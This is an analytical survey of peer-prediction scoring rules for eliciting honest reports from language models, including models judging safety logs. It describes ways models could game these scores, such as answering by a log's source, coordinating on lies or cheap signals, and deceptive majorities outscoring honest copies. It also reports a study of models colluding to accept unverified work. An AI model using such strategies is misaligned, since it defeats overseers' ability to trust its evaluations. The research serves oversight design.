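Kong (2019), in *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks*, found a measure of shared information that avoids this problem. Let a, b, c and d be the chances that Ann and Ben answer high–high, high–low, low–high and low–low. The measure is the determinant of this two-by-two table,

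ad − bc.

In the camera example it is 0.451 × 0.271 − 0.139 × 0.139 = 0.103, half the score of Dasgupta and Ghosh.

Now suppose that Ann says "high" with probability x after a high signal and y after a low one. Multiplying out the new table gives a determinant of

(x − y)(ad − bc).

The factor x − y lies between −1 and 1, reaching 1 only if Ann is honest and −1 only if she swaps the labels. If Ben swaps his labels, ad − bc is negative, and a payment based on the determinant itself would make Ann want to swap hers too. Kong therefore bases the payment on the square of the determinant, which is highest when Ann is honest, whatever Ben does, although swapping pays her the same.

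To estimate the square, the designer splits four questions into two pairs. A pair scores 1 if Ann gives two different answers and Ben gives the same two in the same order, −1 if he gives them in the opposite order, and 0 otherwise. The chance of 1 is 2ad and the chance of −1 is 2bc, so the expected score is 2(ad − bc). The payment is the product of the two pairs' scores. Since the pairs are independent, its expected value is

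4(ad − bc)².

Honest buyers expect 0.042. If Ann says "high" after half of her low signals, x − y is 0.5 and she expects a quarter of what an honest buyer does.

Four questions are enough because (ad − bc)² expands into products of four probabilities, and each product is the chance of a particular sequence of four pairs of reports. No fixed number of reports can give an unbiased estimate of Shannon's measure, because it contains a logarithm. In *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction*, Aznag, Bowers and colleagues (2026) prove that three or fewer questions are not enough for any useful measure that garbling cannot raise. With four or five, the squared determinant is the only such measure, apart from rescaled versions of it.

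The payments are noisy. In the camera example, only 8% of four-question batches give a nonzero payment, and about a quarter of those payments are −1. The payment also depends on the order of the questions. If Ann and Ben both report high, low, high, low, they earn 1, but if they both report high, high, low, low, they earn nothing. Averaging over every way of pairing the questions gives two-thirds in both cases. Aznag and colleagues show that this kind of averaging has the lowest variance of any unbiased estimate from a fixed number of questions.

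*Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality* (Kong, 2026) extends the result to more answers. With n possible answers, 2n questions are necessary and sufficient, so five-star ratings need ten questions. If Ann rates in stars and Ben answers only yes or no, no such score with a fixed number of questions can give Ann a positive expected payment. With three or more answers, the score can also miss information. For example, if Ann can learn something about Ben's grade for an essay from "good" and "fail" but nothing from "okay", the determinant is zero, and so is every other score of this type.

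### What reporters still have to believe

Kong explicitly lets Ann and Ben hold different priors. Honesty is best for every possible table of a, b, c and d, so Ann doesn't need to know which table is right. But the guarantee requires three other things.

1. *The questions look alike beforehand.* Before Ann sees her signals, every question has the same table of chances, and the questions are independent of one another.
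2. *Strategies are the same across questions.* Each reporter applies one rule for turning signals into reports to the whole batch.
3. *Some peer is informative.* For a strict incentive, Ann must believe that at least one honest peer's signals have a nonzero determinant with hers.

The third condition is mild when there are only two possible answers. Eva, who likes the pictures that others dislike, has a negative determinant with her peers. Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule rewards her most for swapping her labels. Kong's score gives her the same score whether she is honest or swaps them. Radanovic and Faltings's impossibility result shows that no mechanism can give everyone in such a mixed group a strict incentive to be honest.

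*Joint-task truthfulness of the DMI mechanism* (Frongillo, 2026) examines what happens when reporters see the whole batch and can break the second condition. If Ann's peers treat every question alike, honesty is still a best choice for her, even if she can choose all her reports together. But if both reporters always say high, low, high, low, they earn 1 every time. In Frongillo's example, two honest reporters earn 1/4 on average when their signals are perfect and high and low are equally common. Giving each person the questions in a different random order would prevent this trick, but language models can read the questions, so they could still agree on which ones should get "high".

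The first condition is the hardest to meet with language models, because a model can usually recognize what a question is about. Suppose each test log in a batch is equally likely to come from system A, which behaved safely in 90% of its logs, or system B, which did so in 10%. Every model judges a log correctly 80% of the time. If the models can't tell which system produced a log, a model that judges one unsafe assigns probability 0.68 to a peer reporting "unsafe" on the same log and 0.50 on a different log, and honest reporting gives it the highest expected score.

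But a model that recognises a log from system A expects a peer to say "unsafe" with probability only 0.38, even when it has found danger in that log. Because this probability is below 0.50, the model does better by saying "safe". Its best strategy is to ignore what it finds in the logs and answer according to which system each log came from.

| What the two models do | Dasgupta and Ghosh's score | Determinant payment, four questions |
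|---|---|---|
| Both are honest | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| One goes by the system, the other is honest | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| Both go by the system | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The designer can fix this by scoring each system's logs separately. Within system A, a peer says "unsafe" about another log with probability 0.26, so a model that sees danger and expects a probability of 0.38 for this log reports honestly again. However, the model may notice differences the designer has not thought of, such as the logs' length or style. Splitting the batch by each of these would leave few questions in each group.

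### Reporters who answer differently

Even if the questions are alike, the correlated agreement rule requires knowing how each pair of reporters' answers are related. *Peer Prediction with Heterogeneous Users* (Agarwal, Mandal and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of students who grade one another's essays. Some grade accurately, some use only the grades A and E, and some give good grades to bad essays and bad grades to good ones. An essay that gets an A from a student who uses only A and E might get a B from an accurate grader and an E from a student who reverses the grades.

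For 1,000 students, there would be almost 500,000 pairs to learn. Agarwal and colleagues instead group the students by how they report and estimate one table for each pair of groups. The data needed then grows only in proportion to the number of students. On eight sets of real crowdsourced labels, the errors from grouping were small even with few groups. These errors, together with those in estimating the tables, set an upper limit on what reporters could gain by a joint lie.

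A designer could group language models in the same way, or by developer and base model. But as with Eva, an honest contrarian looks just like an accurate grader who swaps all the grades, so the two would join the same group and earn the same scores.

*Surrogate scoring rules* use the peers' reports differently. They treat a noisy stand-in for the truth, such as a panel's majority verdict, as an imperfect measurement and correct for its errors. Suppose the panel says "safe" about 10% of unsafe systems and "unsafe" about 20% of safe ones, and a forecaster gives a probability of 0.8 that a system is safe. With access to the truth, the quadratic rule would pay 0.96 if it is safe and 0.36 if it is not. The designer instead pays

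(0.9 × 0.96 − 0.2 × 0.36)/0.7 = 1.13 if the panel says "safe", and

(0.8 × 0.36 − 0.1 × 0.96)/0.7 = 0.27 if the panel says "unsafe".

The divisor is one minus the sum of the two error rates. If the system is safe, the panel says so 80% of the time, and the average payment is 0.8 × 1.13 + 0.2 × 0.27 = 0.96. If it is unsafe, the average is 0.36. These are the payments the forecaster would receive if the designer knew the truth, so she does best by stating her true belief, whatever her prior. *Surrogate Scoring Rules* (2018) takes this correction from methods for training classifiers on noisy labels.

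The designer must know the error rates, and the forecaster must accept them. *Replication Markets* (2020), which discusses these rules for forecasts of whether scientific claims will replicate, describes finding a stand-in with known error rates as the remaining challenge. The panel's errors must also be unrelated to the forecaster's once the truth is fixed. If the models on the panel share her misconceptions, as the evidence on correlated errors suggests they might, the correction would reward her for them.

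### Peer Elicitation Games

*Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (NeurIPS 2025) applies Kong's determinant score to language models. One model, the generator, answers questions, and three others, the discriminators, judge whether each answer is correct. Each discriminator's reward is the sum of its determinant scores against the other two. The generator is rewarded when its answer fits the discriminators' majority verdict.

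The method keeps a table of each model's probabilities for its possible outputs and repeatedly multiplies each probability by a factor that grows with how much the output would raise the reward. The models' weights don't change. The experiments ran ten rounds of this on batches of eight questions. All the models had about 7 billion parameters. The generator was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the discriminators were another copy of it, a DeepSeek chat model and a Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained to reason.

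The paper tested the method on school science questions (ARC), a broad exam (MMLU) and graduate-level science (GPQA). The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Benchmark | Best single discriminator beforehand | Best rival method | Peer Elicitation Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 90.4 | 88.6 | 91.8 |
| ARC-Challenge | 82.9 | 78.0 | 87.0 |
| MMLU | 62.7 | 60.0 | 70.7 |
| GPQA | 17.4 | 18.1 | 22.5 |

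The gains over the rival methods are large partly because those methods took a majority vote that included two much weaker models. Compared with the best single discriminator, the gain is 4 points on ARC-Challenge and 8 on MMLU. The GPQA result is below the 25% expected from random guessing on four-option questions.

It is also unclear whether the models became more honest. On ARC-Challenge, the two weaker discriminators rose from 57% and 60% to 86%, about the same as the strongest. In Kong's theory, an honest reporter states its own signal, and nothing it learns from its peers changes that signal, so the rise looks more like weak models adopting a stronger model's answers. This is possible because the method adjusts each model's probabilities separately for each question, whereas the proof assumes one strategy for the whole batch. The paper includes no test of the same procedure with plain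 agreement as the reward, so the results do not show how much the determinant contributed.

The paper also proves a no-regret guarantee. After T rounds, a model's total shortfall against the best fixed strategy is at most a constant times √T, so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. The proof assumes the models stay close to an honest starting point and the expected reward is concave (curves downwards) there. For two answers and one strategy per batch, though, the expected determinant payment is proportional to (x − y)², which curves upwards. Small adjustments would still move a model towards honesty if x starts above y and its peers are informative, but towards swapped labels if x starts below y.

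In principle, the theory allows for different priors. The paper states that models may hold different beliefs as long as the questions are similar, and its proof that honesty is dominant never compares the models' priors. To make the questions similar, the experiments used the same subjects and problems in every round. This makes the rounds alike, but a model can still tell apart the questions within a round if they cover different subjects, as with the two systems' logs. The paper also assumes that the models' judgements are independent once the truth is fixed, because the models run separately, but they can still share errors. The proof that honesty is dominant does not need this independence, but the majority verdict is less reliable without it.

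### Checking some answers against the truth

A designer who can verify even some of the answers can use a simpler method. With probability p, the designer checks an answer and scores it against a trusted evaluation, and otherwise pays a fixed amount. The reporter's payment never depends on her peers, so she needs no beliefs about their priors, signals or honesty.

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, compared these spot checks with peer prediction. Their main example is students grading essays, where a teaching assistant can mark a few of them. They assume that students can also observe something irrelevant with little effort, such as an essay's length. People or models can always make up such a signal, for example by using a fixed formula to turn the essay's title into a grade. Everyone who uses the same formula gets the same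 grade without reading the essay.

Gao and colleagues prove that for any mechanism that works without knowledge of the prior, there are situations in which everyone prefers reporting the low-effort signal to making an effort and reporting honestly. The mechanism's only input is the reports, which don't show which signal they come from. Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that honesty is the equilibrium with the highest reward, but they assume that no such signal exists.

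Adding spot checks to peer prediction helps, but the combination can require more checks than spot-checking alone. Suppose the payment is Dasgupta and Ghosh's score, a trusted evaluator is as accurate as an honest buyer, and testing a camera costs 0.02. Suppose also that the cheap signal is equally likely to be "high" or "low" and is unrelated to quality.

With spot checks alone, a model that tests and answers honestly earns an extra 0.206 when the designer checks its answer, and nothing extra otherwise. If the designer checks each answer with probability p, testing and answering honestly is worthwhile when 0.206p is at least 0.02, so the designer must check about 10% of the answers.

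If peer prediction scores the unchecked answers, buyers who all report the low-effort signal earn 0.5 whenever the designer does not check, because they always agree on the same camera and agree half the time on different cameras. Honest buyers earn 0.206 − 0.02 = 0.186 whether or not the designer checks. Honesty therefore earns at least as much only if 0.186 ≥ 0.5(1 − p), which means the designer must check about 63% of the answers. To persuade a single buyer to abandon the low-effort signal while her peers still use it, the designer would have to check about 74%.

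Gao and colleagues prove that using spot checks alone never requires more checks than combining them with peer prediction, provided that reporters can coordinate on a low-effort signal in equilibrium and that this equilibrium pays better than honesty when there are no checks. They show that these conditions hold for a wide range of mechanisms, including those of Dasgupta and Ghosh, Shnayder and colleagues, and Witkowski and Parkes. The comparison demands a lot of peer prediction, because honesty must be the best equilibrium for everyone. If a designer is confident that reporters will not coordinate on a low-effort signal, peer prediction may need no checks.

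The fixed payment is the same whatever the model answers, so a model in training learns only from the checked answers. Training then amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning on a small set of checked questions, and the developer has to hope that the model behaves the same way on the rest.

That hope is weakest for questions that nobody can verify. A teaching assistant could mark any essay, so students cannot know which ones are safe to neglect. But if a developer can verify only simple test logs, a model that can identify the simple ones could report honestly on those and report anything on the others. And if the trusted evaluator is consistently wrong, as Bowkis and colleagues expect people to be on hard safety questions, the checks reward the model for repeating the evaluator's mistakes.

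## Pooling many evaluators with different priors

A developer who has no trusted evaluator can have other models score answers. Qiu and colleagues presented such a method at ICLR in 2026. The experts, which supply the probabilities, can be far weaker than the participants whose answers they score, and the developer can pool many of them. Qiu and colleagues offer a proof that, with large enough pools, honesty is nearly a best choice even when every model has its own prior. The experiments are encouraging in some respects, but the proof fails for participants with unusual priors, which need it most.

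### What the score measures

For each question, one participant acts as the source and another as the target. An expert gives the probability of the target's answer twice, first without the source's answer and then with it. The source earns the difference in log-probability:

score = ln Pr(target's answer | source's answer) − ln Pr(target's answer).

Each participant takes a turn as the source for every other participant, and the designer adds up the scores from all the experts. (As printed, the algorithm also scores each answer against itself, but the proofs leave these pairs out.)

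The first term is the payment Lu and colleagues used. The second depends only on the target, so it does not change the source's best answer, but it makes an uninformative answer earn zero. In the camera example, an expert with a prior of 0.7 gives these scores.

| The source reports | Target reports high | Target reports low |
|---|---|---|
| High | 0.26 | −0.55 |
| Low | −0.55 | 0.48 |

Honest buyers earn 0.092 on average, which is the mutual information between their answers.

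With language models, the expert's prompt includes three earlier questions with the source's and the target's answers, so the expert can learn how the target tends to write and where it makes mistakes. The software then measures the probability the expert assigns to the target's actual answer to the new question. According to Qiu and colleagues, a typical answer has 300 to 1,000 words and includes the reasoning, so the reasoning accounts for most of the score.

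In slides for a talk, Qiu and colleagues illustrate the idea with a puzzle. A circle of radius 1 rolls once around the outside of a circle of radius 3. How many turns does it make? The obvious answer is 3, but the right answer is 4. Someone who knows this can guess that most people will say 3, while someone who says 3 is unlikely to guess that anyone will say 4. People with more information should therefore be better at predicting the answers of people with less.

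However, the score does not ask a participant to predict anything. It measures how much her answer helps the expert, and this help is the same in both directions. By Bayes' rule, the score equals

ln [Pr(both answers) / (Pr(source's answer) × Pr(target's answer))],

which does not change if the source and the target swap places. If there are only two participants and the expert's probabilities are coherent, the person who says 4 and the person who says 3 get exactly the same score. With more participants, each total depends on how well an answer fits with all the others, so one person who says 4 among many who say 3 will probably score lowest.

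A related problem, which the slides acknowledge, is that a participant who knows that nobody else has a piece of information gains nothing by reporting it. Qiu and colleagues suggest making the pool so large and diverse that no participant can be sure of being the only one with a given piece of information.

### The guarantee for a shared prior

The first theorem is that if all participants and experts share a prior over everyone's true answers, honesty is an equilibrium and no other equilibrium gives a higher expected score. The proof that honesty is an equilibrium is the same as for peer prediction. To prove that no other equilibrium scores higher, Qiu and colleagues use the fact that an honest participant's expected score is the mutual information between its answers and its peers', which garbling the answers cannot increase.

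The second part also requires the experts to know how the participants are currently reporting. Suppose all the buyers agree to say "low". If the expert knows this, the buyers earn nothing, because it could have predicted "low" without their reports. If the expert still expects honest answers, the buyers each earn 0.48, about five times the honest average. The experts in the experiments were fixed models that could learn about the participants only from the examples in the prompt.

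Experts also receive a score, the sum of the logarithms of their two probabilities, which gives them a reason to state what they believe. The theorem states that every agent gets its highest payoff in the honest equilibrium, but the proof covers only participants. An expert scores highest when all the participants give the same answer, because it can then predict them perfectly. This conflict would matter if a developer trained experts and participants together, which the slides list as a future direction.

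### The guarantee for many priors

The second theorem replaces the shared prior with the assumption that the priors of all participants and experts are drawn independently from one population of priors. Two constants limit how extreme these priors can be.

- *Variability within a prior, I₀.* Learning one participant's answer never changes the probability of another participant's answer by more than a factor of e to the power I₀.
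- *Variability across priors, L₀.* Two models' probabilities that a given participant gives a given answer never differ by more than a factor of e to the power L₀.

Both constants are finite if, for instance, every model always gives each option in a multiple-choice question a probability of at least 1%.

The designer also changes the order of two steps, averaging the experts' probabilities before taking the logarithm. The theorem then states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, no participant can expect to gain more than ε per comparison by lying, provided that the number of participants and the number of experts are each at least

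[16(I₀ + L₀)/ε] × ln[(I₀ + L₀)/ε + |A|/δ],

where |A| is the number of possible answers.

This formula has ε in the denominator, but the corresponding formula in the proof has ε². The proof relies on Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about how quickly an average approaches its expected value as the sample grows. It requires a sample size proportional to 1/ε², so the exponent in the theorem appears to be a mistake. To halve the possible gain from lying, a designer would need about four times as many models, not twice as many.

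With four options and a floor of 1%, I₀ and L₀ are each at most ln 97, or about 4.6. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the printed formula then requires up to 7,500 participants and as many experts. With ε² in place of ε, it requires about 100,000 of each. The numbers are much larger for free text because it allows so many possible answers. If an answer can be any string of fewer than 1,024 characters, one of the paper's examples, the logarithm alone grows from about 5 to about 5,000. Bounds of this kind are usually pessimistic, but the experiments used at most six participants and a handful of experts, so the theorem does not explain their results.

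### A minority that gains by lying

No pool size is enough for some populations. Here is an example that is not in the paper.

Participants can answer a or b. Nine-tenths of the models consider the two answers equally likely and expect any two participants to agree with probability 0.8. The other tenth believe that participants answer independently and that each answers b with probability 0.8. The minority could not instead expect every pair to disagree with probability 0.8, because at least two of any three answers must be the same. These priors are not extreme, since I₀ and L₀ are both 0.92.

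A large pool of experts contains both kinds of model in the same proportions, so its average forecasts are as follows.

| | Chance that a peer says a, after an a | Chance that a peer says b, after a b |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Minority | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Average of all experts | 0.74 | 0.80 |

A minority participant whose true answer is a expects a peer to say b with probability 0.8. Its expected score is −0.48 if it honestly says a and 0.16 if it says b, so it expects to gain 0.64 per comparison by lying. Adding experts only brings their average closer to the figures in the table, and adding participants only gives the minority participant more comparisons with the same expected gain.

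The participant expects to be in this position one time in five, so the gain averaged over both of its possible answers is 0.13. This still exceeds an ε of 0.1, for which the printed formula requires about 1,200 participants and 1,200 experts. Making the minority smaller does not help, because as its share approaches zero, the experts side entirely with the majority and the gain from lying after an a rises from 0.64 to 0.83.

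The equal-beliefs proof explains why. A majority participant whose true answer is b also expects a peer to say b with probability 0.8. Like Ann and Dora, the two participants have different true answers but the same beliefs about their peers. The score therefore gives the other participant the same incentive to say b dishonestly as it gives the majority participant to say b honestly.

The proof of the theorem does not account for this because it first replaces each participant's prior with the population average. The justification offered later is averaging over many targets. But the scored participant uses its own prior in every comparison, so averaging over its peers does not remove the difference in priors.

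### When "ex ante" rescues the theorem

The theorem describes honesty as an equilibrium "ex ante", when participants know the population of priors and the experts' actual priors. If this means before a participant learns its *own* prior, the example is no longer a problem, because the participant has to average over the priors it might receive. On finding that its answer is a, it would expect a peer to say a with probability 0.77, and saying b would lower its expected payoff by 0.76. But private priors require the other reading, in which each participant already has its prior and uses it, as a trained model does when it chooses its answers.

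Even on the favourable reading, the averaging needs a correction. After the source answers "a", the experts' average forecast is 0.74, but the forecast from the average prior is 0.77, because the majority had given that answer a higher probability than the minority had. A designer can remove the difference by weighting each expert's forecast by the probability that expert had given the source's answer beforehand. With a large pool, the experts together then act like one expert with the average prior, and the first theorem applies.

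Without the weights, the average can mislead badly when priors are lopsided. Suppose that 90% of models assign a probability of only 0.002 to answer *a*, but raise it to 0.9 once one participant has given that answer. The other 10% assign it 0.2 whatever the others say. After one participant answers *a*, the experts' average forecast that another will do the same is 0.83. A participant that did not yet know its prior would put that probability at only 0.26, and would gain 0.34 by answering *b* instead.

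Ignorance of the experts' priors can also keep a participant honest. If the minority participant in the first example wrongly thought all the experts shared its prior, it would expect them to ignore its answer and would have no reason to lie.

Training reinforces answers that scored well, whatever the participant believed. If peers agree 80% of the time, a participant whose true answer is *a* scores higher on average by saying *a*, even if it expected the opposite. If a participant in the minority is right to answer *a*, but its peers say *b* 80% of the time regardless, training teaches it to say *b*. It is therefore important that the experts' forecasts fit the other participants' real answers. A participant's own prior matters more when the participant knows about the score and reasons about how to raise it.

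### Tests with copies of one model

Qiu and colleagues used 37,079 questions from standard test sets covering 85 fields, including mathematics, science, law, medicine and reading comprehension. They turned multiple-choice questions into open-ended ones and used the correct answers only to check the results.

In the training experiment, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model was first damaged by training on 50,000 deceptive answers. It was then trained on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the one with the higher peer score. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, even though the only expert was SmolLM-135M, an untuned model with 135 million parameters. The same procedure recovered less accuracy when a 7-billion-parameter model chose the better answers by grading them directly.

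Four copies of the 8-billion-parameter model wrote the answers for this training, and only one had instructions to deceive, so a score that favoured whatever most copies agreed on would probably have worked too. The experiment shows that a tiny expert can help undo planted deception when most participants are honest, but not that the score can bring out something only one of them knows. The same training had little effect on the accuracy of an undamaged Llama.

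The next tests measured how well scores distinguish honest from deceptive answers. The participants were copies of one model with different instructions, and the experts had between 135 million and 7 billion parameters. Direct judges did worse than random guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction improved as the size gap widened, and still worked when the participant was more than 100 times the size of the expert. This result matters because developers need help most with models stronger than any evaluator they trust. Peer prediction took 20 to 80 GPU hours for the whole set of questions, compared with 10 to 30 for direct judging.

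A further test paired one honest copy with one deceptive copy in each of 36 combinations of expert and participant. The honest copy scored higher on more than half of the questions in 35 of the combinations, and its share ranged from 44% to 81%. The size of the expert made no consistent difference in this test. The honest copy's share averaged 74% with a Qwen expert of 7 billion parameters, 58% with one of 3 billion, and 73% with one of half a billion.

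These success rates cannot come from the mechanism in the theorems. With two participants, a coherent expert would give both copies the same score on every question, because the score is symmetric. The honest copy can score higher only because the experts' probabilities are not coherent. For example, a small model may predict a deceptive answer more easily after reading an honest one than it predicts an honest answer after reading a deceptive one. A regularity like this can be useful, but no proof supports it, so a developer would have to check it for each new kind of model.

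None of these experiments varies the participants' priors much. All participants in a test have the same weights and differ only in whether they are instructed to deceive.

### Tests with different models

Qiu and colleagues then compared the 8-, 70- and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, using a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model as the expert. The larger versions tended to score higher. Across fields and models, the average score correlated with accuracy at 0.50, but this overall figure combines very different results.

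| Field | Correlation between score and accuracy |
|---|---|
| Biology | 0.82 |
| Mathematics | 0.80 |
| Physics | 0.75 |
| All science and technical fields | 0.66 |
| All other fields | 0.33 |
| Humanities | 0.02 |
| General knowledge | −0.56 |

The correlations for science and for other fields are based on 123 and 132 data points respectively, evidently from three models in each of the 85 fields. In general knowledge, a developer who trusted the scores would have tended to choose the wrong model or the wrong field. The score works best on questions whose answers follow from a chain of reasoning, and a developer could check many of these answers in other ways. The fuzzy safety judgements that Bowkis and colleagues describe seem closer to the fields at the bottom of the table.

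The three Llama models differ in size but come from one family, and only a few tests mixed families. One test used six models: an honest and a deceptive version each of Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. Another kept the three honest models and only the deceptive Llama. Smaller experts again did better at telling honest answers from deceptive ones. Agreement with an honest majority cannot explain the six-model result, because half of the participants were deceptive.

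Qiu and colleagues also tested a model that nobody had told to deceive. It had learned to mislead people when other researchers trained it on human feedback. The trend with expert size was similar.

Mixing families presumably gives participants more varied priors, but nobody measured by how much. Deception in these tests meant arguing convincingly for a false answer, whereas the private-prior problem arises when an honest model has found something it expects its peers to miss and would score better by leaving it out. To test for this, researchers would have to ask each participant how it expects the others to answer, then check whether honest models with unusual expectations score lower.

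The paper's test of pooling also doesn't closely match the theorem. Qiu and colleagues gave smaller models more weight, whereas the theorem weights all experts equally. They also describe the combined score as a weighted sum of log-probabilities, whereas the theorem averages probabilities. In the example with the minority, averaging log-probabilities would raise the gain from lying from 0.64 to 0.75. With the weights they chose, groups of three or more experts tended to beat their best member, and the advantage grew with the size of the group. Other weights did worse, and with some of them, adding experts could reduce performance.

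### Why larger experts can do worse

Another comparison tested whether scores identify correct answers. The participants were three Qwen 2.5 models and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The table gives the correlation between an answer's score and whether it was correct.

| Parameters of the expert or judge | Peer prediction | Direct judging |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 360 million | 0.10 | −0.01 |
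| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

Peer prediction did best with an expert of half a billion parameters. With the largest expert, wrong answers tended to score higher than right ones.

Qiu and colleagues note that the correlation between a continuous score and a yes-or-no outcome is low even when the score perfectly separates the two outcomes. This explains only part of the shortfall, because a normally distributed score that perfectly separated equal numbers of right and wrong answers would still have a correlation of 0.80 with correctness. The effect also cannot turn a positive correlation negative.

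One explanation for the effect of size compares the expert to a juror and the source to an informant. A capable juror hardly needs the informant because they can work out the answer alone. A weak juror relies on the informant, so an honest informant helps a lot and a deceptive one does a lot of damage. This explains why some scores become less useful as experts improve, but not why some favour wrong answers.

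Shared mistakes could account for that. Suppose a strong expert initially gives the right answer a probability of 0.9. If the source gives the right answer, the expert raises that probability only to 0.95. If the source makes a common mistake, the expert lowers it to 0.5 and gives the other 0.5 to that mistake. The wrong answer then earns 1.61 from each target that shares the mistake and loses 0.59 with each target that is right. The right answer earns just 0.05 from each target that is right. With these numbers, the wrong answer scores higher on average when more than about 22% of the targets share the mistake.

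A weak expert that starts at 0.5 and moves to 0.8 or 0.2 favours the wrong answer only when more than half of the targets share it. This explanation is untested, but it fits both the negative correlation and the better results with small experts.

It also shows that developers would use the scores in a way the theorems do not support. The theorems compare the answers that *one* participant could give, and do not guarantee that the better of two participants' answers will score higher. In the camera example, an honest buyer with a low signal expects to earn 0.13 and an honest buyer with a high signal only 0.07, because low signals are rarer and give the expert more information. Ranking the two by score would penalise the buyer with the high signal for having had an ordinary experience.

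### Participants that coordinate

Both theorems consider one participant who changes its answer while the others remain honest. The slides again recommend large and diverse pools to counter coordinated lies, and compare this to how blockchains tolerate dishonest members. They call these remedies "more like heuristics than robust solutions", and list protecting against collusion and dropping the shared prior as open problems.

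The experiments with deceptive majorities show how the score can fail. Once deceptive copies made up half of a group of four, a 7-billion-parameter expert gave them higher scores than it gave the honest ones. This is unsurprising because the score is symmetric. Let h be the score of two honest answers against each other, d the score of two deceptive answers, and x the score of a mixed pair.

| Deceptive copies out of four | An honest copy earns | A deceptive copy earns |
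|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2h + x | 3x |
| 2 | h + 2x | d + 2x |
| 3 | 3x | 2d + x |

With a coherent expert, two deceptive copies beat two honest ones if d > h, meaning the deceptive answers are better clues to each other than the honest answers are. With three deceptive copies, d > x is enough.

With a smaller expert of 360 million parameters, the honest copies still scored higher when half the group was deceptive, but results were mixed when three of the four copies were. Qiu and colleagues also tested the incentive to be honest by switching one copy between honesty and deception while holding the other answers fixed. With this expert, the copy scored higher on average when it was honest, in every group. A single copy in a deceptive majority would therefore have gained by telling the truth, even in groups where the deceptive copies outscored the honest one.

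Participants can also coordinate without telling a particular lie, for instance by answering according to some feature of the question's wording. The expert has an advantage over the many-question rules here because it also receives the question. If it identifies the feature, it can predict the target's answer without the source, and the participants earn nothing. If it learns from the examples that participants always agree, but does not identify the feature, they earn up to ln 2, or 0.69, on each yes-or-no question. Weak experts are presumably more likely to miss the feature, which is a reason not to take the trend towards smaller experts too far.

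Late-2026 models can sustain collusion with partners from other families. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) had pairs of models check each other's work. They were supposed to accept work only after reading a complete log, but the channel between them was always too small for the full log, and the reward usually favoured accepting anyway. Once a pair had begun accepting unverified work, Cahyono replaced one model with a fresh one from another family. While the reward still favoured accepting, the new pair was doing the same within five episodes in 69 of 90 runs. A diverse pool therefore does not by itself prevent collusion when the reward favours it.

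These models could talk to each other and remembered earlier episodes. When Cahyono stopped the reward and wiped both memories, the collusion ended in every case. A designer of peer scores can keep participants from communicating and start each question in a fresh context, but training the models on the scores would still store successful strategies in their weights. Cahyono also cites evidence that models from one family converge on the same choice more often when they cannot communicate, so copies of one model are probably the riskiest pool.

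### Older models and no replication

Qiu and colleagues tested models from 2024 or earlier, which are at least two years and several generations behind those available in late 2026, such as the GPT-6-Luna model in Cahyono's study. None was a reasoning model of the kind now used for most difficult work. If resistance to deception keeps improving as the gap between expert and participant grows, a small expert might do even better with today's models. But a much stronger participant may also be better at predicting how a small expert will respond, and no participant in the experiments tried to do this.

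No other group appears to have repeated the experiments. The closest follow-up, *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026), used the Bayesian truth serum to train a model not to give in to a user's opinion. It treated 64 answers from one model to the same prompt as 64 respondents, each with a prediction of how the question would be answered. This avoids the problem of private priors because all the respondents have the same weights and context.

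Before training, a 3-billion-parameter model changed 23% of its answers to true-or-false questions when a user stated an opinion. After training without an answer key, it changed 4%, and its accuracy under this pressure rose from 80% to 93%. But the method can only bring out what the model already believes, so it loses the main benefit of asking differently trained models.

Mytsyk and colleagues prove that when everyone in a large group follows the same rule for answering, no rule can earn a higher information score than honesty. A group that inverts every answer earns the same score, as with the label swaps in earlier mechanisms. To avoid this, they rely on training starting close enough to honesty. In two of their runs, the model collapsed into giving one answer to everything. Every response then earns the same score, so training has no signal to correct the collapse.

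Mytsyk and colleagues also compared four mechanisms, all of which have a truthful equilibrium. The Bayesian truth serum and a rule that pays more for matching on rarer answers both reduced the model's tendency to give in, but two versions of the Robust Bayesian Truth Serum did not. The researchers therefore suspect that the extra reward for rare answers caused the reduction, rather than the truthful equilibrium, though they call this a conjecture based on four mechanisms and one dataset.

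Liu got a less favourable result in *Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?* by applying truth-serum scores to the verdicts of four language models on 871 code-review items. Every version was about one percentage point less accurate than a majority vote. The scores did give better estimates of how likely a verdict was to be right, lowering the calibration error by 21% to 32%. Liu attributes the loss of accuracy to the models' shared training data, which makes their errors dependent. Choosing models from different companies may not solve this, since *The Oracle's Fingerprint* found strongly correlated errors among such models too. Liu's models had no stake in the scores, so the study tests whether a truth serum can pick out correct answers, not whether it can make a model more honest.
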